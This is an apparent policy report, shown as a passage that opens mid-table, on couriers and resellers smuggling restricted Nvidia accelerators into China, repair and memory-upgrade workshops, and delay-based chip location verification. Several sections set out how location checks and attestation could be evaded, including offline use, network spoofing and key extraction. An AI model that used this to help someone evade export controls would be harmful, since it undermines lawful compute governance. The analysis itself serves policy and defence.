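| Northwestern Polytechnical University | October 2026 | Two H200s | 874,700 | About 437,000 |
| Shenzhen University | September 2026 | Three H100s | 769,800 | About 257,000 |
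| Wuhan University of Technology | June 2026 | Server with one H100 | 355,000 | 355,000, including the server |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 2026 | Four A100s | 344,000 | 86,000 |
| Beihang University | April 2026 | Four A800s | 489,000 | About 122,000 |
| Public institution in Shenzhen | January 2026 | Six A100s | 484,800 | About 81,000 |

Every purchase in the table except the server would fit in one courier's luggage. The A100 prices roughly match the account of the trader who said in June that a server with A100s cost about 600,000 yuan, or 75,000 per chip if it held eight.

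CNN collected a larger set of nearly 300 records, most of them for restricted chips. World Journal's *CNN：至少6所遭美列黑名單中國大學採購輝達晶片* reports that almost 80 percent of the 90 buyers were universities and almost 14 percent were research institutes. At least six universities on the Entity List had bought fairly small numbers of older chips from little-known sellers in China. CNN could not verify that every order was delivered, and its records are incomplete because some institutions publish notices only locally or soon take them down.

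None of these records shows how the chips entered China. Kate Koren, a former US export control official, told CNN that the A100s might come from stock imported before the controls. The Harbin Institute of Technology paid about $7,000 for an A100 in September 2026, a low price that would fit an old or used card. Northwestern Polytechnical's H200s can't have come from such stock, because Nvidia announced that chip after the controls began.

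The H200s may still have entered China legally. The Wire China reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in July 2026 that a small number of H200 sales to China had gone through. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, however, has said that Nvidia sold none to Chinese companies. The university is on the Entity List and would almost certainly not have received a licence itself, but a licensed buyer could have resold it a few.

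### What one, eight or 64 accelerators can do

Memory is the first limit on what a buyer can do with a few chips. An AI model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a chip must hold them in memory to run the model quickly. At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 70 gigabytes. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it can run such a model with a little room left for the text being processed.

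The speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read every parameter to produce each token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. In July 2024 Tsinghua University announced a purchase of H800 NVL cards with 94 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.9 terabytes per second, according to Burgiss (2025), in *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*. One of these cards could run the 70-billion-parameter model at up to 56 tokens per second for a single user:

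3,900 gigabytes per second ÷ 70 gigabytes per token ≈ 56 tokens per second

That is much faster than a person reads. The card can also answer many users at once, because each time it reads the model's parameters, it can use them for every user. A start-up with two to four cards could therefore run a chatbot for a modest number of customers.

Larger open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, need several chips to run. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they are slightly too large for the 640 gigabytes of memory in eight H100s but fit in the 1,128 gigabytes in eight H200s. Storing each parameter in half a byte shrinks R1 to about 340 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. The student's six cards could have held that version if they were 80-gigabyte A100s.

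Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new material, takes much more memory. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chip also stores the corrections and a running record of earlier ones. Low-rank adaptation needs less memory because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With the original parameters compressed to half a byte each, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 35 gigabytes, so one H100 can fine-tune it this way.

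Training a model from scratch takes about six operations per parameter for every token of training text, and a common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 120 × N² operations. The table applies these rules to H100 modules, each capable of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The calculations assume that the chips reach 40 percent of that speed in practice.

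| H100s | Memory | Largest model they can run, at one byte per parameter | Largest model for full fine-tuning | Operations in 30 days | Model trained from scratch in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 GB | About 70 billion parameters | Under 5 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | About 3 billion |
| 8 | 640 GB | About 560 billion | Under 40 billion | 8.2 × 10²¹ | About 8 billion |
| 64 | 5,120 GB | About 4.5 trillion | Under 320 billion | 6.6 × 10²² | About 23 billion |

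By the same method, the Harbin Institute's six A100s could have trained a language model with about 4 billion parameters in a month. Such a model is useful for research but far weaker than R1, so a buyer who wants a capable assistant will do better to download a large model and adapt it.

Laboratories also use accelerators for physical simulations. In April 2026 an institute rented at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics calculations, under a 375,000-yuan contract that Reuters found. Many of these calculations need double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, and an A100 performs several times as many double-precision operations per second as a B300, which Nvidia designed mainly for AI. The older chip can therefore be the better choice for such calculations.

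### How far this is from frontier training

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a model released in July 2025. A server with eight H100s performs about 8.2 × 10²¹ in 30 days:

8 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 8.2 × 10²¹ operations

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 8.2 × 10²¹ ≈ 61,000 server-months

One server would take about 5,000 years. Finishing in a month would require 488,000 H100s, or about three quarters of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. H100 plug-in cards are slower than the modules in this calculation, so a buyer supplied by couriers would need more cards.

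If the small-volume trade brings in about 2,800 chips a year, one year's supply would take more than 14 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4, assuming all the chips were H100s working together. With 20,000 H100s, the top of the plausible range, it would take about two years.

A less ambitious model is much easier to train. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, not counting earlier experiments. The H800 has roughly the same computing speed as the H100, so the same training would take about five years on 64 H100s, or six weeks on 2,800. Small purchases could therefore produce a strong model only if someone could combine them.

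### Could a buyer pool many small purchases?

Repeating V3's final training in about seven and a half months would take 512 H100s. If each reseller could supply two dozen a month, a buyer could get them from 21 resellers in about a month, or from seven in about three months. Finding that many sellers is plausible, since the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 in 2024. But the "dozens" of chips that many of them offered included A100s, and not every seller could get H100s.

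A buyer would need about 81,000 H100s to match Grok 4's training in six months. Seventy resellers selling at the same rate would take four years to supply that many chips, even if they sold to nobody else.

The buyer would then have to make the cards work together. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips process different batches of text and combine their corrections after every step, so the others have to wait for the slowest one. If a cluster gave A100s and H100s equal shares of the work, the H100s would run at less than a third of their full speed. Engineers can give the slower chips less to do, but they still have to deal with different memory sizes and servers.

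The connections between cards are a greater problem. An H100 module exchanges data with the others on its baseboard at up to 900 gigabytes per second, while a plug-in card usually communicates through its slot at about 128. Servers also need a fast network between them. If 64 H100s in eight servers train a model with 7 billion parameters on 4 million tokens per step, the calculations for each step take about 7 seconds. Each server must also send about 25 gigabytes of corrections to the model, which takes half a second over a link of 400 gigabits per second and 20 seconds over an office-grade link of 10 gigabits. With the slower link, the chips would be idle about two thirds of the time, even if they calculated and communicated simultaneously.

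Fast network equipment is available in China, but it is another controlled product that buyers have to find. C4ADS notes that US export controls cover the switch in Peking University's contract, a Quantum-2 QM9700. The switch has 64 ports at 400 gigabits per second, enough to give each of 64 accelerators its own connection.

Some newer training methods combine the corrections only once every few hundred steps, so they work over slow links and can even be used across separate sites. These methods make pooling chips more feasible, but the buyer still needs skilled engineers, and spare cards because Nvidia won't repair restricted products.

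A buyer with the money and staff to do this could also order matching eight-chip servers from a bulk smuggler, as the electric appliance company did. Collecting 512 cards from 21 shops makes sense only if large orders have become too risky or too expensive. The procurement records and press investigations described here include no buyer who built a training cluster this way. Pooling a few dozen cards for a laboratory is realistic, and pooling several hundred is possible but unlikely.

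### Do a few chips matter for military or surveillance use?

Gregory Allen told CNN that much of China's investment in military AI would start at universities such as Harbin and Northwestern Polytechnical. Both belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group with close ties to the armed forces. A project to recognise objects in drone footage or simulate airflow around a missile may need only a few chips, so the number of chips is a poor guide to their military value.

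Chinese military bodies have openly asked for small quantities of AI chips. In July 2024 a logistics department of the armed forces announced plans to buy servers with four H100s for AI calculations and training large models, according to Burgiss. In January 2025 it sought one server with eight. These notices show demand but don't prove that anyone delivered the chips. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analyses more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traces 374 companies involved in the purchases. It concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the military's access.

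There is less evidence about particular uses. The Wire China reports that Northwestern Polytechnical requested servers that could process data collected by drones, and required that the chips match Nvidia specifications. *With Smugglers and Front Companies, China Is Skirting American A.I. Bans* (Swanson and Fu, 2024) reports that a Times review of university studies found that Nvidia chips and other American technology had aided Chinese research into nuclear weapons and torpedoes. This doesn't show that the chips were smuggled. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its two H200s in October for its management school, which seems an unlikely place for weapons research.

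C4ADS is concerned about Minzu University's facial recognition server because the authorities have used such technology to monitor ethnic minorities. The server's stated purpose was to equip smart classrooms. Face recognition models are usually small enough to run on an ordinary gaming card, so facial recognition depends less on restricted chips than training a language model does.

Nvidia argues that smuggled chips make no military difference because China has millions of domestic ones, "more than enough for every military use". It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the purchases are evidence against its strongest form. A university probably wouldn't pay 437,000 yuan for one H200 if a domestic chip worked equally well, though it may want to keep using software written for Nvidia hardware.

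Renting is a more convincing substitute. In January 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts for servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune models and train them by trial and error. Together the contracts cost about 883,000 yuan, almost exactly what the management school paid for two chips. If the servers are available around the clock, the rent comes to about 11 yuan per chip-hour. At that rate, an H200 would have to run continuously for more than four years before buying it was cheaper than renting. A laboratory may still buy chips to keep sensitive data on its own premises.

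Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Reuters that the United States can't realistically stop every chip, because chips are small and easy to smuggle. He thinks American policy aims to make large clusters hard to build. Small military projects can succeed even if that policy works. One trip like the student's would have filled the Harbin Institute's 2023 order for six A100s, so denying chips to such a buyer would mean stopping nearly every courier.

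## What technical skill do couriers and resellers have?

A courier needs no technical skill to carry six accelerators onto a plane, and some resellers know little about the chips they sell. The skilled people are mostly technicians in Chinese workshops, who repair banned accelerators and rebuild gaming cards for AI. Couriers and resellers can hire these technicians, so what they can do depends partly on what the workshops can do. The known workshops work on circuit boards, memory and power parts, which is very different from defeating a security check inside a chip.

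### Couriers and buyers abroad

Neither the student from Singapore nor the defendants in the Janford Realtor case needed to know how an accelerator works. The student had to pack his bag and get through customs. The Janford defendants allegedly falsified shipping documents and contracts, and Maruccia mentions no tampering with the chips.

Even in the Supermicro case, the largest on record, the accused allegedly relied on non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers that had already gone to China, according to Avellar and Grunewald. One of the accused posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A group accused of smuggling on that scale could have afforded technical help, so it probably saw no need for it.

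People who buy used cards abroad need slightly more knowledge, because they have to avoid broken ones, but anyone who builds computers as a hobby can test a graphics card. Gamers Nexus describes a smuggler, nicknamed "The Plug", who drove around the western United States with a test rig in his Prius. Steve Burke, the editor in chief of Gamers Nexus, says in ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China* that a Chinese buyer in the United States found cards through the second-hand sites Craigslist and Facebook Marketplace.

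The Chinese citizen who shipped processors stripped from graphics cards may have had more skill. If he removed the processors himself, he could do some of the work of a repair shop. The reports don't show whether he did, and they include no other smuggler with that ability. But more capable smugglers may be better at avoiding reporters and prosecutors.

### Resellers

Burke found his first middlemen by searching Alibaba for the names of banned cards. One of them, Vincent, ran a trading company by himself and had no particular interest in chips. He asked Burke whether the RTX 5090 was banned and was baffled to hear that it was, because he could buy it on the open market.

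Other resellers offer technical services. Chinese distributors marketed "plug-and-play" racks of accelerators, according to TweakTown's *$1 billion NVIDIA AI GPU black market smuggling ring unveiled by investigation*, summarising the Financial Times report of July 2025. Most public tenders for A100s required installation before payment, so someone on the seller's side must have been able to connect a server and show that it worked. An ordinary data centre technician can do this, and the reseller could have hired one for the day.

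Some sellers, or their suppliers, use technical skill to cheat. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* describes a counterfeit card with false markings on an older processor and counterfeit memory chips. A repair shop exposed the fake, but it is unclear who made it. A reseller who relies on the printed model number could be fooled as easily as a customer.

### Workshops that repair banned accelerators

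About a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips in July 2025, according to two of them, both in Shenzhen. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters investigation published by BNN Bloomberg, found that the two mainly fixed H100s, along with A100s and other models.

One company had repaired gaming cards for 15 years and began repairing AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company, which repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. Its advertising showed a test room with space for 256 servers, where technicians could simulate a customer's data centre. Another company had switched from renting out chips to repairing them that year. It could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10 percent of a chip's original price.

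These are the companies' own figures, and both are upper limits. Together they come to 8,400 repairs a year. Industry sources told Reuters that a chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, so that many repairs would cover roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips in regular use. Some of those would be A100s that entered China legally before the controls, and others would have come through bulk diversion. The repairs show that China has many restricted chips in service, but not how many came by courier.

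The companies test software, repair fans, replace broken parts, and diagnose and fix faults in circuit boards and memory. The fan repairs suggest that some of the products are plug-in cards, because modules don't have their own fans. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* infers that the workshops can probably also mend connector pins and resolder a processor to its board. A processor can't be repaired if it has cracked or started to separate from the layer connecting it to its memory, but such failures are relatively rare.

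Burke says the processor itself is very resilient, and the part that fails is usually a three-cent transistor or capacitor. A technician has to find the faulty part and replace it without damaging anything else. In mainland China, the Gamers Nexus crew met a man who considered it routine to remove a processor and reball it, which means replacing the balls of solder that connect it to the board. The crew also found workshops that salvaged processors from dead boards. One accelerator at the Chinese University of Hong Kong seemed to contain parts from several defective or spare units, so some restricted cards in use may never have left a factory as finished products.

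The repair business is strong evidence against Nvidia's claim to Reuters that using restricted products without its support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". At the 2025 rates, a repair would cost between 12 and 25 percent of what Chinese institutions paid for an A100 in 2026. A courier's customer can keep a card running for years after its first breakdown, as long as the processor and its memory still work.

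### Gaming cards with extra memory

Other workshops make gaming cards more useful for AI by adding memory. A heavily compressed 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes, which fits on a rebuilt RTX 4090 with 48 gigabytes but not on a standard one with 24.

At least some modification of Nvidia RTX 4090s is factory production, well beyond what a repairer at a market stall could do. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* relays a visitor's account of one factory, where workers took the cards apart and moved the processors and memory to new boards with coolers that suit servers. The factories sold the leftover boards and coolers second-hand. Manufacturers later designed boards that hold memory chips on both sides to double the memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory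 configuration*, a Russian reviewer who took one such card apart judged the board well designed and linked the card to Peladin, a Chinese maker of small computers and graphics cards.

A technician can also buy the new board and cooler as a kit. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090* describes how a Russian technician, VIK-on, used one. The kit cost about $142, and 12 extra memory chips at $24 each would bring the total to $430. Someone who had bought the original card at its list price of $1,599 would have spent $2,029 on a card that sold for about $3,320 in China. The work still required specialised soldering skills and expensive tools.

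TweakTown's *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM spotted* reports finding rebuilt cards on Xianyu, the second-hand site also known as Goofish, and describes them as an established part of the market. TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs* reports that cloud companies also rent them out, for as little as $0.03 an hour. In December 2025 a Chinese repair technician claimed that workshops were already rebuilding the RTX 5080, but TechSpot treated this as unconfirmed. The prices below come from different dates, and most are asking prices.

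| Card | Standard memory | Memory after rebuilding | Price of the rebuilt card | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 48 GB | About $3,320 | Tom's Hardware |
| RTX 4090D | 24 GB | 48 GB | About $2,500 | TweakTown |
| RTX 4080 | 16 GB | 32 GB | Over 10,000 yuan ($1,480) | TweakTown |
| RTX 4080 Super | 16 GB | 32 GB | About 9,200 yuan | TweakTown |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 GB | 22 GB | About $500, on eBay | TweakTown |
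| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 32 GB | Not reported | TechSpot |

Many of the cards rebuilt with extra memory didn't have to be smuggled. The RTX 4080, for example, is weaker than the RTX 4090D, which Nvidia designed to stay below the US export limit. The extra memory lets a legally imported card run models that would otherwise need a more expensive product, though it doesn't make the processor faster. The rebuilt cards have no factory warranty, and it is uncertain how well they hold up under constant AI work.

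A rebuilt card also needs modified firmware, the low-level software that starts the card and specifies how much memory it has. VIK-on used a leaked version. TechSpot supposes that modders are using information leaked when hackers broke into Nvidia's systems in 2022. If so, the workshops themselves mainly contribute board design and soldering.

### Repairing a board and defeating a security check

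A technician who replaces a memory chip or a power part can test the old part, buy a new one and see whether the card works. Soldering skill doesn't help anyone get past a check on signed firmware, because the manufacturer signs its software with a secret cryptographic key and the chip won't run software without a valid signature. An attacker would need a mistake in the design or a leaked secret, and finding a design mistake takes a security researcher.

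*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the H100 has this kind of protection. Nvidia permanently stores keys in the processor during manufacture, and the chip verifies its firmware each time it starts. It can also use its keys for attestation, which means proving its identity to a remote computer. The keys stay with the processor when someone moves it to a new board, so a repaired or rebuilt H100 would still identify itself as the same chip.

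Location checks depend on those keys staying secret, because anyone who extracted one could make another device pose as the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it unclear how well the H100's key is secured. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. They write that extraction might be possible with laboratory instruments made for examining and altering the inside of a chip. The reports on Shenzhen's repair shops don't mention such instruments or any attempt to extract a key, and a well-funded state laboratory would be a more plausible attacker.

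The leaked gaming firmware is still a reason for caution, because modders have run unauthorised software on Nvidia cards without any known attack on the keys. It is unclear whether a similar leak would help anyone get around the protections on data centre chips.

### Could one specialist supply many small sellers?

A small trader doesn't need technical skill if he can buy a solution that someone more skilled has already worked out. The upgrade of the RTX 4090 to 48GB of memory is a precedent. According to HotHardware's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB*, VIK-on's modified board came from Chinese modders with the firmware already loaded, so he only had to do the soldering.

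Smugglers could afford a similar product for defeating location checks. If it cost as much per card as a repair did in 2025, treating six cards would cost $8,400 to $16,800. That is 14 to 28 percent of the $59,400 that the owner of the student's six chips might have made on them, so the trip would still be profitable, though noticeably less so.

A workaround that exploited a software flaw would be the most dangerous kind, because it could be copied at almost no cost and so spread the furthest. But a specialist who sold it to dozens of shops would struggle to keep it from Nvidia, which could buy a copy, fix the flaw and stop accepting responses from chips running the old software.

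A physical attack would spread much more slowly, since each chip has its own key and the attacker would have to repeat the work on every chip. If many chips shared one stolen key, the company running the check could notice the same identity appearing too often. Future designs could make physical attacks harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of separate security circuits on each chip, so that an attacker would have to make thousands of precise alterations per chip.

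Tee and Happel suggest identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of keys. In a test with 24 H200s, their method identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one measurement and every time from the better of two. They have not yet shown that these differences stay stable over a chip's life. Repairs, for example, could change them.

A specialist could also sell a service that falsifies a chip's location over the network, without touching the chip. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that evaders could manipulate response times or take over the servers that measure them. One such service might have many customers, which makes it a better fit for small sellers than extracting keys. However, it would need network equipment and staff, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still describes large-scale spoofing as a theoretical concern. Customers would also have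 trouble telling whether the service worked, because the result of the check would be on somebody else's server, and this would be a serious drawback in a market with so many fake offers.

No public report appears to describe anyone selling a workaround for location checks. This is weak evidence that the checks are hard to defeat, because smugglers have encountered almost none. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had shown its location software privately but not released it, and planned to make it optional.

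A market could develop if the checks became compulsory, as they would under the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined a draft of the bill. The draft did not specify how to verify a chip's location once someone had compromised its protected environment, and it set no penalty for users who send false signals.

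## Would location verification reveal a chip that was carried in?

Location verification can show that a working chip is near where its owner says it is. It can't find a chip that is switched off or disconnected, and a small buyer can use a smuggled card for years without connecting it to the internet. In the best-developed proposal, delay-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place (a "landmark server") sends the chip a message and times the reply.

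### How a timed reply limits the distance

The timed exchange relies on attestation and follows what *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls a challenge-response protocol. One round works like this:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge containing a new random number and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the signature.
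3. The landmark server records when the reply arrives and checks the signature, which identifies the chip. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time.
4. The verifier converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the message has to travel both ways. For a round trip of *t* milliseconds, the limit is:

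maximum distance = 200 km × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 km × *t*

If a round trip takes 1 ms, the chip is at most 100 km away. The delay includes the time the chip spends signing, so the true distance is usually well below that limit.

Suppose a company in Singapore registers an H100 card at its data centre, but the card is now running in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A signal through fibre-optic cable takes at least 13 ms each way, so the card would need at least about 26 ms to answer a landmark server in Singapore. The real delay would be longer, because cables don't run in a straight line and network equipment adds delay. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the round trip would take about 17 ms. A card still in the data centre could answer within a few milliseconds, so a verifier who accepted only replies under 10 ms could rule out Shenzhen.

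A slow reply is harder to interpret. A delay of 40 ms could come from a card in Shenzhen or a card in Singapore with a congested connection. The landmark server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion only adds delay. The verifier can also combine measurements from several landmark servers, or use past data to calculate which location best fits all the delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* still considers such network methods insufficient on their own, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates their precision as relatively low.

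Telling Singapore from Shenzhen doesn't require high precision. But if a card meant to be in Singapore is in Shenzhen, the Singapore test can only fail to confirm that it is in Singapore. To establish that the card is in southern China, the verifier would need a fast reply from it to a landmark server in that region, most obviously in Hong Kong.

### Why Hong Kong and Shenzhen are hard to tell apart

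The centres of Hong Kong and Shenzhen are about 30 km apart, which adds only 0.3 ms to a round trip. Delays on a city network can ordinarily vary by that much. If a card responds to a landmark server in central Hong Kong in 1 ms, it is within 100 km of the server, but that area includes all of Shenzhen as well as Macau.

A landmark server in the city centre would be roughly 27 km from the boundary, so it would need a reply in under about 0.27 ms to prove that a card was on the Hong Kong side. The time the card takes to sign its reply could exceed that limit on its own. If signing took half a millisecond, the verifier could establish only that the card was within 50 km, however close it actually was.

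A closer landmark server would help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that the measurement can be very precise if the server is very near the chip. A server in the same building could confirm that a card was in a particular Hong Kong data centre, if the verifier knew how long signing took. But each site would need its own server, and someone would have to make sure nobody moved it.

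American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. If location verification places an unlicensed H100 within 100 km of central Hong Kong, the chip is in the wrong place whether it is in the city or on the mainland. Not knowing which is a greater problem for investigators who want to find out whether a card is still in a Hong Kong warehouse or has crossed to a mainland buyer.

Vietnam, one of the transit countries in the C4ADS trade data, is a harder case. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark server there would need a reply in under about 1.4 ms to prove that a card had not crossed the border. A data centre in the city could reply that quickly, but a site farther away would need its own landmark server nearby.

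### One card in four situations

The card from Singapore illustrates what a verifier would learn at each stage. Suppose it worked normally in the data centre until Monday, when an employee removed it and sold it to a broker.

An accelerator card in a suitcase has no power, so it can't receive or answer a location challenge. The verifier has only a record of the card's last reply, and a courier could deliver the card within a day or two, while its silence could still be mistaken for routine maintenance. A new card still in its box would have no earlier reply on record. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method works only once someone has installed and networked the chip, so it can't detect diversion during transport.

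That gap applies to some of the couriers' known sources. The broker behind the student's six chips had contacts at distributors and computer assemblers. Such companies hold chips that are not yet in service, so a verifier has no reason to expect a reply from those chips.

**Used offline.** A laboratory in Shenzhen now puts the card into a server with no internet connection. The card can run a downloaded language model, fine-tune it or simulate airflow as well as it could online. The verifier still receives no response, which could equally mean that the card is broken or in storage. Working offline would seriously hamper a company that rents out computing power, but would hardly affect a laboratory with four cards.

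**Online with voluntary software.** Connecting the server to the internet doesn't change much if the owner can choose whether to take part. Nvidia's monitoring program runs on the server that holds the card, so it stayed behind when the card left Singapore. The new owner would have to install the program and enrol the new server with Nvidia, and has no reason to do that for a smuggled card. The program in Singapore could still report that a card had disappeared from the old server.

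A careless owner may still reveal a chip by accident. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300s in China Telecom's network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava found them through another Nvidia monitoring tool, which operators sometimes leave open to outsiders without a password, but it could not determine where the chips physically were. Thirty-two B300s would fill four eight-chip servers, so a courier did not carry them in, but leaving the tool open could also expose a single card.

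**Online under a mandatory check.** Suppose every registered chip must answer regularly and its owner must explain any long silence. If the card in Shenzhen answers, its reply will be too slow for a card in Singapore, and a fast reply to a landmark server in Hong Kong would show that it is in the region. If it doesn't answer, the verifier learns that a particular company can't account for a particular card. The verifier can then question that company, but still doesn't know where the card is, who carried it or who uses it.

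This is the only one of the four situations in which disconnecting the card can still lead to an inquiry, but the timing depends on how long a card may go without replying. If owners had 30 days to explain a missing reply, a courier could deliver the card and a reseller could sell it long before anyone inquired. The check could then help identify the original seller, but it would rarely help recover the card.

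### Nvidia's software and the products it covers

Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install themselves. The program collects data but can't change how a chip works, and the company said its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. An Nvidia official said at the time that the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned the company about whether such features could give the United States access to Chinese systems.

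Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, free of charge, as Fleet Intelligence. Its dashboard shows customers a location for each machine, but Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes these locations as "compute zones" that the customer assigns. A newly enrolled machine appears as "Unassigned". The guide doesn't describe any measurement of distance, so a zone is only the customer's own claim about where a machine is, unless Nvidia compares it with other data.

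Accounts differ on how well Nvidia can locate its chips. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the company can tell if its chips appear where they are not permitted. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses its monitoring software. Both may be partly right, because the software sends technical data to an Nvidia cloud service but may not always report where a machine is. Jacobs also points out that optional software is unlikely to control smuggling, since operators can decline it.

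In November 2026 Nvidia made enrolment in the software a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia to become official partners, according to the same Tom's Hardware report, which relays Bloomberg. Partners get preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data centre processors at the time, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but it disclosed no penalties. It also did not say when the requirement would start or exactly how it would verify locations, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes.

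In October an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that tens of millions of the company's processors were in use in approved countries. If that is right, Fleet Intelligence covers no more than about 1 percent of them. Its share of data centre chips could be higher, because the spokesperson may have been counting gaming cards too.

The software also offers the least protection for the products that couriers can carry. In its May announcement, Nvidia listed support for Hopper data centre chips, which include the H100 and H200, and for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia's installation instructions, *RPM Installation*, confirm that Hopper chips run the software without attestation.

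| Product | Can a courier carry it? | Monitoring by Fleet Intelligence | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Yes, as a card | Not in the May list, though the program accepts its generation | No |
| H100 and H200 | Yes, as cards | Yes | No |
| B200 and B300 | Hardly, because sellers offer them in heavy servers | Yes | Yes |
| RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 | Yes | Nvidia offers the service only for data centre chips | None announced |
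| RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | Yes | Nvidia offers the service only for data centre chips | None announced |

The entry for the A100 needs a caveat because the installation check described by Nvidia doesn't show that the company can verify an A100's identity. The check accepts five generations of chips, including Ampere (the A100's generation) and Ada Lovelace (the RTX 4090's), which suggests that the program can run on machines with A100s. The check tests for a chip's generation, so it also doesn't show whether the service would accept a gaming card such as the RTX 4090.

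Without attestation, the software can report that an H100 is in a certain server, but Nvidia has no cryptographic proof that the report is true. The obstacle is only partly in the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has already built a rudimentary version of delay-based verification for the H100, and TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was exploring ways to support Hopper and Ampere chips. Adding attestation for the H100 and H200 would do more against courier smuggling than any further improvement for the B300.

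The Huaqiangbei traders whom Mint describes as unworried by the stricter tracking dealt mainly in gaming cards, which the tracking doesn't cover. Their confidence therefore doesn't show how well tracking works on data centre chips.

### Will the check become compulsory?

By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was likely to become law but had not yet passed. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year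 for half a century.

The committee's version of the bill required the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, declarations by companies, and timed signals from the chips as possible mechanisms. According to ZDNet Korea, the bill doesn't force manufacturers to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and the department may waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness.

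Eastland describes a similar choice in December, between location tracking and inventory monitoring, and reports that the three China-related bills in the package had changed very little. The Commerce Department could therefore comply with the law by requiring periodic stock counts. The fourth situation, in which every chip must keep responding, would arise only if the department chose timed signals and set consequences for missed responses.

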